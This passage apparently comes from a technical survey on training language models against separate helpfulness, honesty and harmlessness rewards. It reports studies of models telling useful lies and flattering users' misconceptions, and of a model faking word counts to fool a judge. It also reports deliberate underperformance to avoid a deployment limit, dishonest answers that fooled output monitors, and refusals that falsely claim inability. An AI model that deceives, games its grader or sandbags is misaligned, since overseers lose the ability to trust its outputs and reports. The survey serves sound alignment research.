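$$\sigma\big(\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

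over held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is the summary that the criterion prefers, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\pi$ gives their probabilities under the policy.

By this measure, no method can improve on both criteria for pairs where they conflict. On such a pair, $y^+$ for quality is $y^-$ for conciseness, and $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, so any gain on one criterion is an equal loss on the other. If the held-out pairs also conflict 60% of the time, and $a$ is the measure's average on the pairs where the criteria agree, the two measures add up to $0.6 + 0.8a$. RACO's better combined result must then come from the 40% of pairs on which quality and conciseness agree.

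The BeaverTails test doesn't have this limit, because the policies wrote new responses. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, another method that doesn't need a reward model. They used four models with about 4 billion parameters each, and instructed the judge, GPT-5.1, to put harmlessness before helpfulness.

With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the time in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won more than half the time in five of the eight (the range was 47% to 71%). With 20% of the weight on helpfulness, it won less than half the time in at least three. Chen and colleagues explain that at that setting RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which this judge would mark down. All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comparison used 166 judgements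 or fewer. The standard error would then be at least 4 points, so some results near 50% could be due to chance.

RACO and the plain weighted sum used the same data and weights, so RACO's clearest wins suggest that some of the trade-off came from how the gradients were combined, not from the criteria themselves. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which also uses gradients to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, reports a better balance than policies trained on only one of the two rewards. These baselines are easier to beat, because training on one reward doesn't penalize a decline in the other criterion.

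## Where honesty conflicts with the other two criteria

Most measurements of conflict compare helpfulness with harmlessness, because the largest preference datasets leave honesty out or treat it as part of helpfulness. But a helpfulness label records only what a rater preferred at the time, so if raters prefer a pleasing falsehood, a reward model trained on their choices will score it higher. This weakens a theoretical reason for giving honesty less attention. Askell and colleagues argued that honesty reduces to the other two criteria, since people value it and a system that serves them well will therefore be honest.

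### Telling the truth or being useful

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a false statement can be more useful than a true one. A language model plays a forest guide, who tells a tourist the value of one colour or pattern before the tourist picks one of three mushrooms. The tourist knows nothing about mushrooms. In one patch, the best mushroom is red with spots and the worst is blue with stripes. Spots are worth +1 and red is worth 0. Telling the tourist that spots are worth +1 is true and helpful, while saying they are worth +2 is false but still helpful. Saying that red is worth 0 is true but doesn't help.

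Liu and colleagues gave each statement a utility

$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honest}}$$

where $U_{\text{honest}}$ is 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and $U_{\text{helpful}}$ is the average value of the mushroom the tourist would then pick. They estimated the $\lambda$ that best explained each model's statements. Suppose a true statement leads to an average value of 0.5 and a false one to 1.0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the true statement wins by 0.75 to 0. With $\lambda = 0.85$, the false one wins by 0.70 to 0.575.

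| Model | Reasons step by step first? | True statements | Helpful statements | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, before RLHF | No | 63% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Mixtral, after RLHF | No | 91% | 72% | 0.50 |
| Mixtral, after RLHF | Yes | 57% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 70B, before RLHF | No | 41% | 51% | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B, after RLHF | No | 59% | 74% | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B, after RLHF | Yes | 57% | 94% | 0.90 |
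| GPT-4 | No | 100% | 90% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 100% | 91% | 0.32 |

Training on human feedback made both Mixtral and Llama 2 more truthful and more helpful. In the game, GPT-4 never made a false statement and was still helpful about 90% of the time, so a statement that was both true and helpful was usually available.

Step-by-step reasoning shifted several models towards helpfulness, but most of the loss of truthfulness came from the RLHF version of Mixtral, which fell by 34 points. None of the other six models fell by more than 8 points, and Llama 2 before RLHF rose by 15. Mixtral's fall is hard to interpret because only 62.5% of its answers without reasoning were in a usable format, compared with 94.1% with reasoning.

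Some of the false statements may also be mistakes. In one published example, Mixtral correctly worked out that a spotted green mushroom was worth +1 in total. It then told the tourist that green was worth +1, although green was worth -1. The model may have chosen a useful lie or confused the mushroom's value with the colour's.

A second experiment gave the model one statement, which it had to either make or withhold. Of the statements Mixtral chose to make, 30% were true before RLHF and 76% after. For GPT-4 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning, the share fell from 94% under neutral instructions to 44% under instructions that put tasty mushrooms first and allowed lying. This drop shows that the model follows instructions about priorities, but it is weak evidence of how the model would settle the conflict without them.

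### Agreeing with the user

In the mushroom game the false statement helps the listener, but human preference data can also reward false statements that only please the listener, a problem known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than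 about 6 percentage points.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a common misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time.

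The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues chose each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 according to a similar reward model, while people wrote the corrections without any details. The reward model may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their detail and polish. A later experiment avoids this problem because one language model, instructed to agree with the user, wrote all the candidates. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 candidates would still have picked a sycophantic response about 25% of the time. The Claude 2 reward model picked one about 75% of the time, so on roughly half of these misconceptions it picked a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

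Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model then picked truthful responses more often. It evidently had information about truth that its usual score didn't fully use. A separate honesty head might be able to use that information.

Agreeing with a user can be honest, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement before measuring how raters responded to agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

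| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | -2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user made an invalid moral claim. Visitors to Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, and raters for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, slightly preferred responses that resisted invalid claims. Raters' preference for flattery is therefore too simple an explanation for sycophancy. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many examples of justified agreement could still learn to reward agreement in general.

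AI judges can also increase undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It showed 2.95 percentage points more undeserved agreement than the same model trained with rubrics that played those values down. However, they had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased undeserved agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

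Filtering out responses that agree with the user may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more sycophantic after training on preference data in which overt agreement was rare, and slightly less common in the chosen responses (5.93%) than in the rejected ones (6.41%). The effect depended on which two models had written the chosen and rejected responses, so whatever caused it was apparently spread across the data.

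### Rewards for guessing

Honesty can also lower a model's score when the scoring doesn't use human preferences. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) conclude that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says when it is unsure. As an example of guessing, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

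A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, guessing pays only when

$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up facts can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

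The same arithmetic applies to a correctness head. If its training labels give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, the head will score a guess higher, while a good honesty head will score the admission higher. Much of that conflict comes from scoring the two equally when a wrong answer often does the user more harm than no answer. With a suitable penalty for wrong answers, both heads would score the admission higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models can learn human raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so guessing can be rewarded outside benchmarks too.

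Teaching a model to admit ignorance seems to have little effect on how helpful it is with other tasks. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) reports that average helpfulness on requests for things like summaries and creative writing went from 5.56 to 5.54 out of 10 according to one AI judge and from 8.62 to 8.61 according to another. These scores don't measure what users lose when the model declines a factual question that it might have answered correctly.

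### Does a refusal have to be dishonest?

Honesty can conflict with harmlessness when a model declines a request and gives a false reason, like the response claiming that nobody can pick the neighbours' lock. Huang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment* (2024) that training for harmlessness encourages such false reasons. Their models often said that they "cannot" answer a harmful question that they could answer if someone asked it differently.

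Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes honest from dishonest behaviour in three chat models. By this measure, responses to harmful questions looked less honest than responses to ordinary ones, especially in the opening words, where the refusal usually comes. When the researchers strengthened the honesty pattern, the share of harmful responses rose from 2–6% to 8–22%.

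It isn't clear that honesty caused the rise. Huang and colleagues strengthened the pattern in two ways. The one that produced more harmful responses also made two of the three models less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The other raised both accuracy and harmfulness in all three models, which is better evidence for their view. But the measure also flagged words that can't be lies, such as "a", so it probably picks up more than honesty. Strengthening the pattern could have made the models refuse less often for some other reason. Strengthening unrelated patterns by the same amount would show whether the effect is specific to honesty.

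Their training results also count against a general conflict between honesty and the other two criteria. Ordinary preference training on HH-RLHF raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 24.0% to 29.9%. Adding a term that rewarded the honesty pattern raised it to 30.9%, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses by 54% to 42% when judging helpfulness and harmlessness. The gains from the extra term are small, but all three criteria improved.

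The argument depends heavily on the word "cannot". "I can't help with that" is false if it means the model lacks the ability, but it can be true if it means the model isn't allowed to help or won't. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A refusal such as "I won't explain this, because it could get someone hurt" withholds just as much dangerous information without claiming an inability. A reward model trained on badly worded refusals could therefore show a conflict that better wording would remove. Researchers could test this by rewriting each refusal to say openly that the model is declining, then scoring both versions. If the honesty score rises and the harmlessness score stays the same, the wording caused the conflict.

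Openness may not remove every conflict between honesty and the other two criteria. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define an honest act as one that gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. On this account, a speaker who deliberately says less than the listener needs is somewhat dishonest even if every word is true. An open refusal should be more honest than a vague answer, because the listener knows that something is missing. How much information an AI system owes its users depends on its role, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider poorly defined.

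In a few cases, even a well-written refusal does harm. If a murderer asks whether the intended victim is hiding in the basement, declining to answer may give the victim away. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would call a lie here dishonest but justified. Such cases are real conflicts between honesty and harmlessness, but they are far rarer than clumsy refusals.

A false answer can also be hard to spot. In the tests reported in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, dishonest responses to harmful requests fooled every monitor that, like a reward model, read only the output.

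### Honesty, accuracy or tone

An honesty head trained on AI ratings, such as ArmoRM's, may measure whether a response's stated confidence fits the facts, or it may measure only factual accuracy or only tone, either of which would be easier to learn.

An answer's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. A head that simply rewards hedging would therefore give slightly higher scores to wrong answers on average, while one that rewards confidence would give high scores to most wrong answers.

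Researchers could tell these possibilities apart with questions that have known answers. For each question they would write a right and a wrong answer, each in a confident and a hedged version of about the same length. The scores below are constructed to show what different heads would do:

| What the head learned | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
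| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Confident tone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Hedged tone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Confidence that fits the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Only the last head changes its preferred tone depending on whether the answer is right. The size of this change is

$$I = (s_{\text{right, confident}} - s_{\text{right, hedged}}) - (s_{\text{wrong, confident}} - s_{\text{wrong, hedged}})$$

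which is 0.8 for the last head and 0 for the others. The test works only on questions whose answers the reward model's backbone knows, so a value near zero on obscure facts could just mean that the head can't recognise the errors. It also uses the truth as a stand-in for what the writer knew. A model that guesses correctly should still hedge, but the test would treat confidence as the better choice.

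The mushroom game can separate honesty from helpfulness. Its prompts list the value of every colour and pattern, so the reward model doesn't need outside knowledge. An honesty head should score the true statement "Spots are +1" above the false "Spots are +2", although both help the tourist, and it shouldn't give "Red is 0" a lower score for being true but useless. To test for sycophancy, researchers could add a line stating a mistaken belief of the user's. The honesty score of a correct answer shouldn't fall just because the user disagrees with it.

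These tests would still miss statements that are true but misleading. In an example that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take from earlier research, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A head that had learned only to check facts would score her answer highly. A test could include such answers alongside frank ones and state the hidden fact in the prompt, so that the head could detect the omission.

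### Rewarding a separate confession

Even a head that passes all these tests can't reliably tell a lie from a sincere mistake in the same words, so MASK questions the model itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that also questions the model. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a report, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

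A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it. With ordinary criterion heads, the helpfulness and honesty scores apply to the same text, so someone has to decide how much each counts. Confessions avoid that decision because their honesty is scored separately from the main answer.

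OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating or making things up. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all responses, including good ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. Most of the missed confessions weren't lies, because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake.

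The reward model for confessions can be fooled too, so the method relies on honesty being easier than a second lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but the model can easily admit the fake and point to the evidence. If the reward model accepts such an admission more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than lying.

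OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to say so and to admit that doing so broke an instruction. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved. Results got worse on one test, in which a model may deliberately do badly to avoid a rule against deploying models that score too high. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say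 why.

They also gave confessions to an AI monitor that looks for signs of what influenced a model's answer. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues note that these tests don't suit confessions well because the tests mostly concern hints and biases, not wrongdoing. A confession also answers only the questions developers think to ask.

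Confessions report dishonesty in the main answer but don't prevent it. The main answer still has its own reward, which has to cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and everything else, and OpenAI says confessions don't solve the problem of balancing them.

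## Turning several scores into one training signal

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number per response, so a developer with separate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scores has to combine them using a rule called a scalarisation. The choice of rule matters most on prompts where the criteria conflict, because different rules then favour different responses.

### Weighted sums

The usual rule gives each criterion a fixed weight and adds up the results:

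$$R = \sum_j w_j r_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

A weighted sum assumes that gains on one criterion can make up for losses on another at a fixed rate. As a result, some good compromises can never get the highest combined score. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness. All three are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both criteria. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, their combined scores are $w$, 0.45 and $1-w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the middle response never wins. This is true for any $w$, so varying the weights with the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does, doesn't help.

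With the KL penalty, the policy still gives the middle response some of the time. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often and both weights are 0.5, the middle response's share falls from 33% to 23% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to 0.3% at $\beta = 0.01$. But no choice of weights raises its share above 33%.

One reply is that the developer is training a policy rather than picking a single response. A policy that gives the first response half the time and the third the other half averages 0.5 on both criteria, which beats the middle response's 0.45, so the middle response isn't on the front when judged by averages. But each user gets either a fully helpful answer with a harmlessness score of 0 or a harmless answer with a helpfulness score of 0. If every user needs at least 0.4 on both criteria, only the middle response meets that requirement.

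Trying different weights in a weighted sum also takes a lot of compute and storage. Lee and colleagues point out that each weighting needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. Some researchers therefore train one policy that users can steer by stating weights, as with MAESTRO. Gradient corrections such as RACO's change how training trades off the criteria, but they still start from weights the developer chose.

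### The minimum and the product

Two simple rules do choose the middle response:

$$R = \min_j r_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \prod_j r_j$$

Taking the minimum gives the three responses scores of 0, 0.45 and 0, and taking the product gives them 0, 0.2025 and 0. Under either rule, a very good score on one criterion can't make up for a zero on another.

Using the lowest score as the reward makes sense only if the scores share a scale, so that 0.4 for helpfulness is as bad as 0.4 for harmlessness. It also ignores every other score. Two responses that score 0.3 and 0.9 for helpfulness get the same reward if both score 0.3 for harmlessness, so a policy that is weak on harmlessness gets no extra reward for becoming more helpful. And if a single head underrates a response, the reward can be too low even when the other heads are accurate.

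The product of the scores rises when any one score improves, as long as the others are above zero. Doubling all the scores on one criterion doesn't change which response wins, but moving the zero point can. Scores of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) have products of 0.18 and 0.25, so the balanced response wins. After adding 1 to every score, the products are 2.28 and 2.25, and the unbalanced response wins. Negative scores are a worse problem, since two scores of -3 have the same product as two scores of 3. The product therefore suits heads whose scores run from 0 to 1, but not raw Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero.

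### Safe-completions: helpfulness times safety

OpenAI multiplied the scores together to train GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound. o3 fully answered the one phrased as an engineering question and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

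The new method scores the response instead. For response $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where the safety score $s_i$ is 1 if the response fully complies with the content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h_i$ also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

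Indirect helpfulness is essential here. If helpfulness meant only doing the task, a refusal would score $0 \times 1 = 0$, the same as detailed instructions for a crime at $1 \times 0 = 0$, so training would not favor the refusal. With indirect helpfulness, a refusal that suggests a licensed professional might score $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The wider definition also removes some of the conflict between the scores before they are multiplied, much as the clause "as long as this isn't harmful" does in Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness.

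When the scores are multiplied, greater helpfulness can still offset lower safety. A fully helpful response with a borderline violation ($h = 1$, $s = 0.5$) earns the same reward as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful ($h = 0.5$, $s = 1$). Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but the formula enforces this only where the safety score is 0.

To test the method, they trained two models with the same architecture and amount of safety training, one with the new method and one with the older refusal training. AI graders judged the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe responses when it was plainly benign or malicious. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than 1 point higher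 on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that difference follows from the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a response with safety advice, and 3 to a response with concrete alternatives.

Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. OpenAI didn't show them its content policy, so they judged safety by their own standards. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and the share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

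These results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the two models also learned from different example responses before reinforcement learning. The new model was trained to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. Isolating the effect of multiplication would require training two policies on the same two scores, one with $h \cdot s$ and one with a weighted sum.

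### Adding log-sigmoids

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ran a comparison closer to that one. Their rule makes Bradley–Terry scores suitable for a product by first turning them into probabilities:

$$R = \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_j(x,y) - r_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_j^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, one that is just good enough on criterion $j$. The derivation has three steps:

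1. Call a response good on a criterion if a rater would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_j - r_j^{\text{ref}})$.
2. Assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each criterion is independent of the others. The probability that the response is good on every criterion is then the product of these probabilities.
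3. KL-penalised training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. If $R$ is the logarithm of the product, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies it by the probability that the response is good on everything.

The formula follows because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Adding the transformed scores therefore works like a logical AND. Subtracting the reference score also removes any constant that a head adds to all its scores for a prompt.

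Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria, while response B has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. A has an 81% chance of being good on both, and B has about a 45% chance, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies A's probability by a factor 1.8 times as large as B's. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on their sum would not favor either one.

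The transform also gives almost no reward for improving an already good score. At $\beta = 1$, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't detect such a small difference reliably, so a policy trained on raw scores may be optimizing for the reward model's errors.

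The reference responses now determine how much each score influences training, as the weights did before. If the helpfulness reference is low, most responses pass it easily, so training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues could use "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference when training for harmlessness alone, but no stock phrase is good enough on helpfulness. They therefore estimated how the starting model's responses score on each prompt and used a percentile of those scores as the reference. When they trained for both criteria, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile.

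They trained one small reward model on each half of HH-RLHF and used both to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model. The gap was largest at long distances, where the baseline's success rate fell as its policy exploited the reward models. Close to the starting model there was little exploitation, so the advantage there probably came from the AND effect. In tests on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made results worse.

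The success measure favours the transformed sum because, like the sum, it requires a response to be good on both criteria. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons, so it could share faults such as HH-RLHF's preference for incompetent answers over harmful ones. The independence assumption is doubtful when one rater judges both criteria, because a halo effect would link the two judgements.

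### Setting a limit on harm

All the rules so far let helpfulness compensate for at least some harm. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it.

Meta used a switch between scores for *Llama 2*. The policy's reward was the safety score if the prompt was of a kind likely to draw an unsafe response or if the safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This prevents a gain in one score from offsetting a loss in the other, but the result depends heavily on how the developer classifies the prompt. In the medicine example, if the question counts as risky, only harmlessness matters, and R5, which does little more than suggest asking a pharmacist, gets the highest reward. If the question doesn't count as risky and the threshold is 0.35, R2 gets the highest reward because its harmlessness score of 0.4 is just high enough, although raters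 judged it harmful. A switch also puts two different scores on one scale. R1 gets its harmlessness score of 0.2 while R6 gets its helpfulness score of 0.1, so a harmful plan gets a higher reward than a refusal.

Dai and colleagues used a more flexible limit in Safe RLHF. Ideally every response would stay within the limit, but reinforcement learning can't guarantee this, so they limited the average:

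$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $r$ is helpfulness, $c$ is the cost model's estimate of harm, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The limit works only if a cost of zero has a fixed meaning, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes the cost above zero for responses labelled harmful and below zero for responses labelled harmless.

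The policy in effect trains on $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a weight on harm, except that it changes during training:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \big(\mathbb{E}[c] + d\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and a moving average of recent costs estimates $\mathbb{E}[c]$. When harm exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and $\lambda$ rises. When harm is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness again.

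In the second of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues started with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$, so the average cost had to be -3 or less. Suppose the policy's average cost is -1, which is 2 above the limit. Then $\ln\lambda$ rises by $0.04 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 0.04$, and $\lambda$ becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.04} \approx 0.52$. Consider a risky response with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of 2, and a cautious one with a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of -4:

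| Multiplier | Reward for risky response | Reward for cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.52 | 1.95 | 2.03 |

The two responses tied before the update, and the cautious one now scores higher. If the average cost later falls to -5, the same calculation brings $\lambda$ back to about 0.50.

Because the step is proportional to $\lambda$, the multiplier responds slowly once it is small. If a long safe period has reduced it to 0.01 and the average cost then rises to 2 above the limit, the multiplier needs about 1,200 updates to return to 0.5.

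A larger weakness is that the limit applies to the average. If nine responses in ten have a cost of -6 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is -4.4, which satisfies the limit of -3 even though one response in ten is clearly harmful. The three responses from the weighted-sum example show the same problem. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.45, the policy with the highest average helpfulness (0.55) gives the (1, 0) response 55% of the time and the (0, 1) response 45% of the time. More than half of its responses have a harmlessness score of 0. If each response had to meet the limit, the middle one would be the most helpful choice.

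Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, in a test judged by GPT-4. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the changing multiplier did. The fixed weights were far apart, so one between 2 and 5 might have done better. After three rounds of training with their method, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the model much more helpful. These gains weren't all due to the limit, because each round also added new comparisons and, from the second, new adversarial prompts.

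Later work keeps the limit but doesn't always enforce it the same way. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier update for multimodal models, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the average limit. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates a response.

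### Weights from the ratings themselves

Developers can also set weights by how reliable each score seems to be. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, did this for a reward model with ten heads, each trained on one safety rule, such as avoiding discrimination or protecting privacy. A large Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on every rule. For each rule, Li and colleagues measured how often the human-preferred response had the higher rating, and they also computed the entropy of the ratings:

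$$H_j = -\sum_z p_j(z)\log p_j(z)$$

Here $p_j(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$ on rule $j$. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with high entropy predicted human preferences less well, with a correlation of -0.84 on HH-RLHF and -0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-H_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-H_k/\tau}}$$

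Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2, so two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The method needs no extra training, because the ratings already exist.

Their explanation is that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses. They also prove that Bradley–Terry training of the weights leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones. But this proof doesn't cover every high-entropy rule, because a rule whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 could still order every pair correctly. The case for using entropy therefore rests on the measured correlation, which comes from ten rules about one subject.

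ENCORE was 88.5% accurate on the safety category of RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a trained gating network. Most of the 3-point gain over equal weights came from one of the category's five tests, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With an older Llama backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%.

ENCORE's weights would be harder to justify for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Maximum entropy rises with the number of possible ratings, from 0.69 for a yes-or-no harmlessness label to 1.61 for a five-point helpfulness rating. If ratings were spread evenly across both scales, harmlessness would get 61% of the weight just because its scale has fewer steps. Weighting by reliability also ignores importance, and a developer may care a great deal about honesty even though it is hard to rate.

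### When one score drowns out another

The weights assigned to the scores may not reflect how much each score influences training if the scores have different spreads. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO takes each response's total reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

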